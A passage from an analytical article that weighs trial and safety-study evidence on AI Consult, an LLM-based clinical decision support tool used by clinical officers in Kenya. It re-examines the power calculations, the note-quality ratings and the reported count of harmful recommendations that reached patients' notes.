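These findings are compatible. If one treatment error in 50 leads to treatment failure, and the tool prevents 7.2 errors per hundred visits, as in the earlier study, then it prevents about 1.4 failures per thousand patients. The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per thousand to one more, which includes an effect of this size. But the researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or ten per thousand. Detecting a fall of 1.4 per thousand would take roughly 150,000 patients in each group, before allowing for patients who share an officer.

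The ratings show that officers with the tool wrote notes and plans closer to what physicians consider good care. They don't show that the tool made patients healthier, and the trial doesn't show that the rated errors were harmless. Better notes and plans are worth having if the physicians' standards are sound, particularly for mistakes whose effects take longer than 14 days to appear, such as untreated high blood pressure. A hospital that wants to claim fewer injuries needs evidence about injuries, but serious ones are rare in primary care, and the trial recorded six deaths.

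### Sixty-seven of 115 harmful recommendations

Chen and colleagues cite a more alarming figure from an earlier study of AI Consult as evidence that people don't reliably catch an AI system's errors. In the first version of the tool, officers had to press a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had pressed the button. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the harmful content appeared in the final notes.

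The details make the figure less alarming. The physicians rated 78 of the 115 as minor concerns. Officers adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42. Penda's quality team checked the patients' later records and found no resulting injuries. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that many were judgement calls.

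The same check found that most of the major cases involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. That treatment would appear in the final notes even if the officer ignored the AI. Failing to catch the mistake is a real fault in the tool, but the tool didn't cause it.

This also weakens the study's most striking comparison. Officers followed 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115), but the advice fully or partly removed the danger in only 22% of the visits where their own first notes contained one (118 of 547). Agweyu and colleagues infer that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. But removing a danger requires a change, and an officer can "follow" an endorsement of a bad plan without making one. An officer who never read the advice would therefore be counted as following harmful endorsements and failing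 to remove dangers. Officers made no changes because of the AI in 62% of visits.

Penda's own quality team had earlier reviewed 100 randomly chosen responses from the same version of the tool. One visit had too little documentation to assess, and the team found nothing unsafe in the other 99. If the true rate of harmful responses had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none among 99 would have been about 3 in 10,000. If only major concerns counted, the rate would have been 2.5% and the chance about 8%. The two groups of reviewers probably used different definitions of unsafe.
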